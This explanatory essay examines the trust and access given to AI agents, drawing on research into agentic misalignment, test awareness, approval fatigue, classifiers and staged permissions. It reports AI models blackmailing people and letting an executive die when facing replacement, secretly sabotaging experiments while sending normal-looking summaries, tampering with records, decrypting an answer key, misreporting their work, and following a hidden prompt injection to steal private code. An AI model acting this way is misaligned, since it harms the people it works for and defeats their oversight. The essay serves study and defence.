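| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
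| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

To commit blackmail, the model only needed to read and send email, as any email assistant does. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential documents when the company's goals conflicted with their own instructions, and VentureBeat describes this willingness as nearly universal. In the most extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room during a life-threatening emergency, and the model could cancel emergency alerts, a permission meant for drills. When the models faced replacement and their goal conflicted with the executive's plans, most took actions that led to his death.

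Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic agreed, describing the server-room scenario as "extremely contrived". It said it had forced models to choose between failing at their goal and doing harm. Real work usually offers other options, such as raising the matter with someone. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in actual use. Futurism, a technology news site, said the scenarios probably didn't reflect real use but defended testing the worst case.

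Given this criticism, an owner can't use a 96% rate in an invented company to estimate how likely blackmail is in a real one, where it could be thousands of times less likely. But the results do show that safety training had not made these models incapable of such conduct, and that none of their developers had avoided the problem. An owner who assumed that an email agent could do nothing worse than send a foolish reply had underestimated the worst-case loss.

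### What changed in newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. It says earlier models probably did because Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models for good behaviour mostly on ordinary chat, without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it didn't carry over to models acting through tools. A developer's evidence about how a model behaves as a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave once it has access.

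A model can score perfectly on a test because its training resembled the test, and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic tried training a model on examples that closely resembled its tests, in which the model declined to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the answers to include ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. It achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of quite different examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Anthropic considers that result more reassuring because the training was less like the test. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

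Anthropic concedes that its methods can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action by itself.

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used simulations to look for new failures. In one, the model is the main research agent at an AI company and can edit code, run experiments and post messages. The project's leader has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. In another, the founder of a failed start-up asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers ran each simulation 20 times per model.

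| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered with it openly | Tampered with the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Claude Opus 4.8 is perhaps the only model in the table that does well throughout. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but nearly always helped to hide the payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the records but overrode the research team in more than half its runs. An employer would have reason to worry about both. GPT-5.5 went wrong in opposite directions within the same simulation. In one run it replaced the line recording the payment, and in another it used the founder's laptop to warn his investors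 after he had told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules call for a refusal in such cases.

The researchers warn against using these numbers to rank models. They developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would have led that model to misbehave. The samples are also small. Ten of the twelve models in the sabotage test never secretly sabotaged the work in 200 runs, but that is only 20 runs per model. By the rule of three, zero cases in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 15% (3/20), even in this same scenario.

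### Models that recognise a test

All such tests assume that a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere, but models increasingly remark that they may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that one OpenAI training run had increased how often a model did so from 2% to 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that the increase followed training aimed at improving the model's capabilities, not training against deception. A developer may therefore cause such an increase without intending to.

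A test can become useless if the AI recognises it. In an example from the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions that require searching the web. In two cases it failed to find the answer honestly, inferred that it was being evaluated, worked out which test it was taking, and decrypted the answer key. Another 16 attempts failed.

The evidence on whether recognizing a test makes models behave *better* is mixed, according to the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so it did not sabotage less often when it mentioned a test. But training a model on documents that describe how tests work can raise its safety scores without it mentioning a test, so counting such remarks will miss some of the effect.

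*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a badly aligned agent to a disloyal employee who passes every security check. It concludes that no test before release can detect an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. This is true by definition, so it can't show that such agents exist or how common they would be, but it does show that passing more tests of the same sort wouldn't rule out such an agent.

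Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent at several levels of autonomy, with different tools, with and without other agents present, and at different times. This makes it harder for an agent to behave well only under one recognisable set of conditions. The tests also come closer to the access the agent will have in use.

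### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Models still fail tests, and developers sometimes act on the results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could do harder work with less human help.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at keeping to its instructions about access. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some cases it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,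 said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is finished, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make an agent persist through obstacles without also exceeding the limits on what it may do. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with simulated tools, models similarly turned to more powerful tools after less powerful ones failed. A persistent agent has to tell whether an obstacle is a fault to work around or a refusal to respect.

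In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, ability rose while something like integrity fell. An owner who treats each new model as a better version of the last, and carries over its permissions, would have been wrong here. The case also counts against the gloomiest view of testing, since this model misbehaved while OpenAI was watching. But the press reports gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar it fell or whether earlier models cleared it comfortably. OpenAI said that it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, and the reports gave no new release date. (An escape by an agent during training eight days earlier involved a different model, according to Mint.)

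### Reading a model's reasoning

An agent that misreports its own work also makes its record of use less reliable, because owners often learn what an agent did from the agent itself. One remedy is for a person or another program to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

Reading a model's reasoning can sometimes reveal sabotage that its reports hide. In one of the sabotage simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file that the experiment needed with one full of zeros, so the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It then sent the team a summary describing a normal run. In its reasoning, it had written that cancelling the job would alert people, and that the key was "to intervene subtly". A supervisor who read this could have stopped the run. In the simulation, Gemini admitted what it had done when the project leader asked precise questions about whether anything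 had changed.

Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence. Lynch and colleagues treat these transcripts with caution because they may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Researchers are therefore trying to examine the calculations inside models. The Jerusalem Post mentions one Anthropic method, Natural Language Autoencoders, which converts a model's internal activity into readable text. An owner can't yet rely on such methods to decide whether to grant access. If they became dependable, they would provide the evidence about "process" that Lee and See describe, and might expose a model that behaved well only in tests.

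Models also produce far more reasoning than people can read, so developers use other models to check it. Lynch and colleagues tested whether such a checker reports honestly. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview's answers depended on how people would use them. It gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time when told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, but only 16.7% of the time when told that a "yes" would have that effect.

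Stricter wording reduced wrong answers to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer, which its developer allows. Checkers from other companies gave between 1.1% and 14.4% wrong answers under the original wording. This is some reason to choose a checker from a different developer. But the researchers had picked refusals involving issues that Claude models tend to care about, and checkers from other companies might care about other issues. The study used GPT-5.5 to score the simulations, including those in which GPT-5.5 took part.

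### Evaluation by outsiders

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and it decides which tests to run, which results to publish and what counts as a pass. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can act against this interest, but an owner who relies on such restraint still has to trust the developer.

Outside evaluators can report what the seller might prefer to leave out. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, and found that in a simulation it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. A customer could act on that finding, for example by withholding credentials that would let the model publish software.

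Independent tests share the other weaknesses of testing. An outside evaluator also builds simulations that a model may recognise, and runs too few to detect rare failures. It may depend on the developer for access to the model and have little time before the release. It also examines the model, whereas an owner installs a whole system with particular tools, credentials and colleagues. For that reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular outside reviews of how an organisation gives agents their privileges. Publishing the evidence helps too. Lynch and colleagues put their transcripts online, so a reader who doubts a result can check what the model did.

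### The developer's liability

People trust surgeons and accountants partly because those professionals answer for their mistakes. An AI can't pay damages, lose its licence or go to prison, but its developer can be made to pay. This gives the developer a reason to find faults before customers do.

A developer's willingness to accept liability can also be evidence that its AI is safe to trust with access. The developer knows more about its model than any customer does, so an offer to cover losses suggests that it expects few of them. If a company advertises an agent as safe to run a firm's payments but accepts no responsibility for wrong ones, it may be less confident than its advertising implies. This evidence is imperfect, because a rich company might cover losses to win customers, and a small one might promise compensation it could never afford.

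Liability is most useful for moderate financial losses and much less useful for the harms that make broad access frightening. Many software suppliers could not repay a loss as large as Knight Capital's, and money can't make a leaked diagnosis secret again or bring back passengers killed in a plane crash.

Someone must also be able to prove who was at fault. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents together wrongly approve a payment or update a record. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and keeps its own partial log, so nobody can easily establish which agent or design choice caused the error. The agencies tell organisations to specify in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. If an organisation can't name these people before it grants access, doing so is unlikely to be easier after a loss.

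## Human approval and widening access in stages

Human approval, a rule that a person must agree before an agent takes a given action, should prevent losses that liability can only compensate afterward. It also seems to make wide access safe. A purchasing agent could hold credentials for every account a company has, and the company would lose nothing as long as a clerk refused each wrong payment. The owner wouldn't need to trust the model or guess which permissions a task requires.

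Preventing wrong payments then depends on the clerk. If she refuses only half of them, the other half go out, and the agent's wide access makes them more damaging. Approval also tends to cover changes but not reading. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file, but it could read files without asking, so its approval prompts did little to limit its access to information.

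### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August, it put the figure at 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic describes a problem it calls approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests may deserve approval. Let *d* be the share of requests that a careful user would refuse. Let *m* be the share of those bad requests that the user approves anyway, and *f* the share of good requests that the user refuses. Then

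approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*.

Suppose 7% of requests are bad. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly the bad ones has an approval rate of 93%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 7% of requests at random has the same approval rate, but approves 93% of the bad requests. An owner needs to know *m*, the share of bad requests a user approves, but can't calculate it from a log of approvals unless someone has worked out which requests were bad.

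Other evidence does suggest inattention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. However, a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one only because they prefer another approach. Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written standing approvals for some commands. Many of these approvals were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

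For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A tool that turns ten quick approvals into a permanent permission may therefore be basing that permission on the user's fatigue.

Some approval prompts give even an attentive user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a routine-looking command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

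### Testing the reviewers

Researchers can measure *m* directly by showing people requests they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if they were tiring.

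The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and people may take more care with their own computers. Anthropic also had a product to promote as the alternative. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers for their approval to justify much extra access.

Two independent experiments found results that were better but still not good. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these seven. The figure falls to about 32% without a call to the airport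 to confirm a flight, which most people approved and many would consider helpful.

Another group in the experiment first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They might have been expected to do better, since they could rule out whole categories in a calm moment. But they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall they blocked fewer such actions than the people who approved everything one by one. (Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less clean than it could be.)

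A better approval prompt might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an ordinary one hides the problem. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so to spot the problem, the person approving the request would need to know what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier.

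The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
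| Details, the user's original instructions, and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose last thousand prompts were harmless. Even with the best prompt, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

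### Automation bias

Psychologists observed something similar, called automation bias, long before coding agents existed. People tend to follow an automated system's suggestions and overlook what it doesn't flag. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended something the gauges contradicted, about 65% of its users did it anyway.

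People can also defer more to a machine than to another person. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), participants received predictions from either an algorithm or a human. The predictions were almost identical, and the researchers told participants that both sources were equally accurate and typically missed by 15 to 20 percentiles. Participants were still less likely to adjust the algorithm's predictions than the human's.

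In the same experiment, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over the human when they had to hand over the decision completely. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. An approval step may similarly encourage an owner to grant access they would otherwise have refused. If the reviewer then catches little, the company is worse off than if it had never relied on approval.

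### A classifier in place of the prompts

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to allow each risky action. It works as follows:

1. Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the user's project without a check, since the user can undo the edits.
2. A separate probe scans web pages and other material the agent reads, and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection.
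3. Before any other action, a quick filter decides whether the action looks dangerous. If it does, the model examines the action again at greater length and either allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the human.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page could manipulate the classifier into approving an action.

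In the March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the last figure is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

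The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, so they may have been easier to spot than the 52 real cases.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

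An outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs found no successes in 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was little for auto mode to prevent.

The evidence favours auto mode over prompts that people barely read, but not over careful review. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

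### How experienced users supervise

People who stop approving an AI agent's individual actions may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

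Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that regulators should ask whether people can intervene when it matters, and should not require a person to approve every action.

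The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% is real but small beside the growth in automatic approval, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

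Watching an agent also works only when there is time to act. A programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a clerk who sees a payment leave, or a diagnosis go to the wrong person, is too late to stop it. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so programmers' habits may be a poor model for law, medicine or finance.

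The agent can take on some of the work of oversight by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but not when an attacker has persuaded it that nothing is unclear.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. Their study of a computational biology laboratory describes three practices: auditing work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent while it runs.

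### Must a person always be in the loop?

Two American officials disagreed about keeping people involved in AI systems' work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, and that his agency was taking this approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could involve a person at every step after staff cutbacks and with limited help from contractors. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to employees.

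Rojas may be the stricter of the two on access. He said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, because today's models aren't mature enough without strong safeguards, and he wanted restricted access and continuous monitoring to make up for the missing approvals.

A rough calculation supports his point about staffing. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 33 seconds checking each one, the median for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. The checks would take more than nine hours, so one agent would need more than one full-time reviewer. An agency without enough reviewers will probably end up with quick, careless approvals that formally comply with the rule.

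But Phogat's principle doesn't have to mean that a person approves every step. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would have eight decisions a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take 80 minutes. The 0.8% is Claude's own estimate, though, and about half of the sample was software work. A customs agency handles police and travel records, where any disclosure is irreversible, so its share of irreversible actions could be much higher.

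Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions seems a better use of people's time than requiring it for every action or for none. It still depends on sorting the actions correctly, and the invoice example shows that a harmful action can look routine. Access limits therefore have to cover the actions that reviewers don't see.

### Widening access in stages

Instead of granting wide access and relying on approval, an owner can start with narrow access and extend it as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening access in phases, but an owner has to decide what ends a phase. Here is an invented plan for a company that receives 100 invoices a day, most of them under £100:

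| Stage | What the agent may do | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments, which a clerk checks and makes | 3,000 correct drafts in a row, and no drafts for fake invoices that staff have planted |
| 2 | Pay existing suppliers up to £500 each and £10,000 a day in total | 3,000 correct payments, and the bank refuses payments over the limits when staff attempt them |
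| 3 | Pay existing suppliers up to £2,000 each and £40,000 a day in total | A new decision about whether any further increase is worth the risk |

The company should write down the tests before it starts. Otherwise a manager who is pleased with the agent can decide afterwards that 2,000 drafts with two small mistakes were good enough.

The company can use the agent's record to estimate how often it will make ordinary mistakes. By the rule of three, 3,000 correct drafts leave an error rate of up to 0.1% plausible, or one wrong payment every ten days. The daily cap limits the loss if the agent goes badly wrong. If staff check the account every evening, the company should lose no more than about £10,000 at stage 2, whatever the agent's record. Before moving to the next stage, the company should ask whether it could bear the worst-case loss there, as well as whether the agent passed the test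 for leaving the current stage.

Each grant of access should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Otherwise permissions pile up, because people ask for access when they need it but rarely mention when they no longer do. Access should also lapse if the manager responsible for the agent leaves. Expiry can be automatic and quick. For example, GitHub can already issue applications tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories.

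**Revocation.** Someone must be able to withdraw access at any time without the agent's cooperation. Staff should practise this, since an agent may have copies of a credential elsewhere, and requests already under way may still go through. The agent must also be unable to change the controls. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which agents can edit a user's project files freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change the file that sets its own permissions.

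When the model changes, the agent should go back to an earlier stage. This needn't take another month, because the company can run the new model on last month's invoices and compare its draft payments with what the clerks paid. But this comparison mainly tests ability. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authorised tasks, so the company should also repeat the tests with planted invoices and attempted overpayments. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the company may not know that it needs to retest the agent.

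Anthropic introduced auto mode gradually too. It began as an option, became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The August announcement reported extensive testing. For the move to business customers, it gave an approximate date but named no result that would delay the move, and a date alone is a weak reason to widen access.

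### The treacherous turn

Widening an AI system's access in stages assumes that good behaviour with a little access is evidence that the system will behave well with more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how this could fail in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI has goals its owners would object to, and knows they would shut it down or restrict it if they found out. While it is weak, its best strategy is to cooperate. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it has no further reason to cooperate. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn.

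The argument concerns what a clean record can tell an owner. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the AI is waiting, after the record = odds before × P(clean record if waiting) / P(clean record if sound).

If a trustworthy AI and one waiting for wider access before it misbehaves would both behave perfectly in the early stages, a perfect record has probability 1 in either case and doesn't change the odds that the AI is trustworthy. Ten thousand correct payments would then be no evidence against later misbehavior. A more capable AI might also behave better early on because it understood what was at stake, so improving results wouldn't settle the matter either.

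The argument's weak point is its assumption that a waiting AI would conceal itself perfectly. If it had even a 1% chance of giving itself away on each task, its chance of getting through 300 tasks undetected would be about 5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the AI wasn't waiting. Today's models do give themselves away. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in more than half of the simulations described earlier, and GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits while OpenAI was testing it. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. This is reassuring about present systems, but we can infer little from it about a future system that is better at waiting, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

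An AI can also fail seriously at a later stage without any plan to deceive. Wider access exposes it to new situations, tools it has never used, and systems that are more valuable to attackers. In either case, the owner would see a good record followed by a serious failure.

Parts of the staged plan help in either case. The payment cap works whatever the agent intends, and expiry limits how long it can misuse any one grant. Revocation helps if the harm is slow enough for someone to notice and the agent can't block it. Tests of the limits, such as the attempted overpayments, remain informative because they check the bank's controls rather than the agent's character. Counting correct payments helps least, even if the count is repeated for a new model.

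The caps must also apply to all agents together. A thousand copies that can each lose £10,000 a day can lose £10 million in a day if they all turn against their operators at once or the same flaw affects them all. Given Bostrom's objection, good behaviour in any number of earlier stages can't justify a final grant that would let an agent do damage nobody could survive or repair.

### Elastic least privilege

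The stages above take months, but the access an agent needs changes within a single task. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", a system that would widen and narrow access minute by minute. The proposal is untested, and its worked example comes from a short simulation with illustrative numbers.

The idea of charging for access dates back to at least 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff a supply of risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. A concern in later versions was that people would find the constant decisions tiresome. An AI agent can compare how many tokens its options require before every action without getting tired, although nobody knows whether it would act on the comparison.

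The proposal sets four limits:

- The *baseline* is the small amount of access an agent always has, at no cost.
- The *envelope* is the most it may hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- The *ceiling* forbids certain operations and combinations outright. In the example it bans deletion and administrative changes, and applies Meta's Rule of Two, so a session can't combine untrusted input, private data and a way to change things or communicate externally.
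- The *budget* pays for temporary access above the baseline. It refills over time, and when it runs out the agent drops back to the baseline.

Each piece of temporary access has a weight, *w*, which could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It comes as a lease lasting at most 60/*w* minutes, so an agent can read for an hour but write for only 20 minutes before it has to ask again. While it holds *k* such leases, the cost per minute is

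cost = *s* × (*h*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *h*<sub>*k*</sub>*w*<sub>*k*</sub>).

The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches the ceiling. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session already has. If the session has one of the Rule of Two's three properties, φ is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. If it has two, *s* is 3. A third would make *s* infinite, so the system refuses any request that would add it, whatever the budget.

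The other multiplier, *h*, makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for each earlier request, including refused ones. Each increase halves every 30 minutes.

The example returns to the coding assistant with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Its budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Its baseline lets it read issues on two public repositories, which already counts as untrusted input. The user asks it to fix a failing build in one of them:

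1. At minute 40, the assistant takes permission to read the code. This costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute.
2. At minute 46, having found the fault, it asks to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so *s* becomes 3. The recent request has raised *h* for the new lease to about 1.22, and the total is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
3. At minute 52, it finishes and gives up both permissions. The task has cost about 93 units.

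Holding both permissions from the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units. An assistant that took prices into account would therefore read first and hold write permission only briefly, which also leaves less time for anything to go wrong.

At minute 90 the user asks for a summary of the issues in the other public repository. One of the issues contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the hijacked assistant requests access to a new private repository every minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth repository. At minute 96 it tries to open a public pull request, but the ceiling blocks it. At minute 100 the remaining budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the system asks the owner and adds later requests to the same question. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the assistant loses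 access to all eight repositories. At minute 125 it tries to publish again, but the ceiling blocks it because the session is still marked as having read private data.

The ceiling prevented the theft here. The budget only limited how many private repositories the hijacked assistant could read and for how long, and eight is still a lot. If the agent starts with a full budget and gets no extra credit from the owner, it can hold at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 weighted minutes of extra access over an hour. That is enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour, or fewer once the multipliers apply, but copying one may take only seconds.

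The ceiling can also block legitimate work. A programmer who wants to move code from a private repository to a public one needs the combination of access it forbids, and would have to get an exception. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use up the budget and leave the agent unable to do its job.

Over a longer period, the system would suggest changes to the baseline. The owner could make a permission permanent if an agent keeps leasing it, and could remove permissions that nobody uses. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use shows that an agent needs access, not that permanent access is safe. They want owners to review these suggestions over time because each addition can look reasonable while the total grows too large.

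The central open question is whether agents would respond to the prices. The earlier experiment with cost labels on tools is mildly encouraging, though the labels often only delayed the use of powerful tools. The researchers propose comparing visible prices alone with prices backed by an enforced budget. If prices work only when the budget is enforced, the elaborate pricing adds little to a simple limit.

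The proposal also sends its hardest cases to a person. In the example, the owner sees one request for access to 22 private repositories during a task meant to summarise public issues. This request should be easier to refuse than 22 separate prompts, though Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing whether it is.

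## What happened when AI systems had broad access

Parkinson and colleagues want to reduce the excess access that agents hold, and there seems to be a lot of it. In May and June 2026, 1Password, which sells password and access management tools, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data no one had approved, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as people had approved. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that stayed active after the task ended.

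1Password has a commercial interest in these answers because it is building a product that issues credentials to agents. The staff who gave them also may not know everything their agents can access. A third of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to "non-human identities" with too much privilege, but that term also covers ordinary scripts and automated accounts, so agents may not have caused all of these incidents. One IT manager said an agent with overly broad permissions took data from the wrong system, which made the company's reports inaccurate until staff traced the cause.

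In some of the best-documented incidents, an agent misused access that its user had given it. In others, an agent got into systems that nobody had meant it to reach. An owner can prevent misuse by withholding permission, but this helps less against intrusions because the agent never had permission.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

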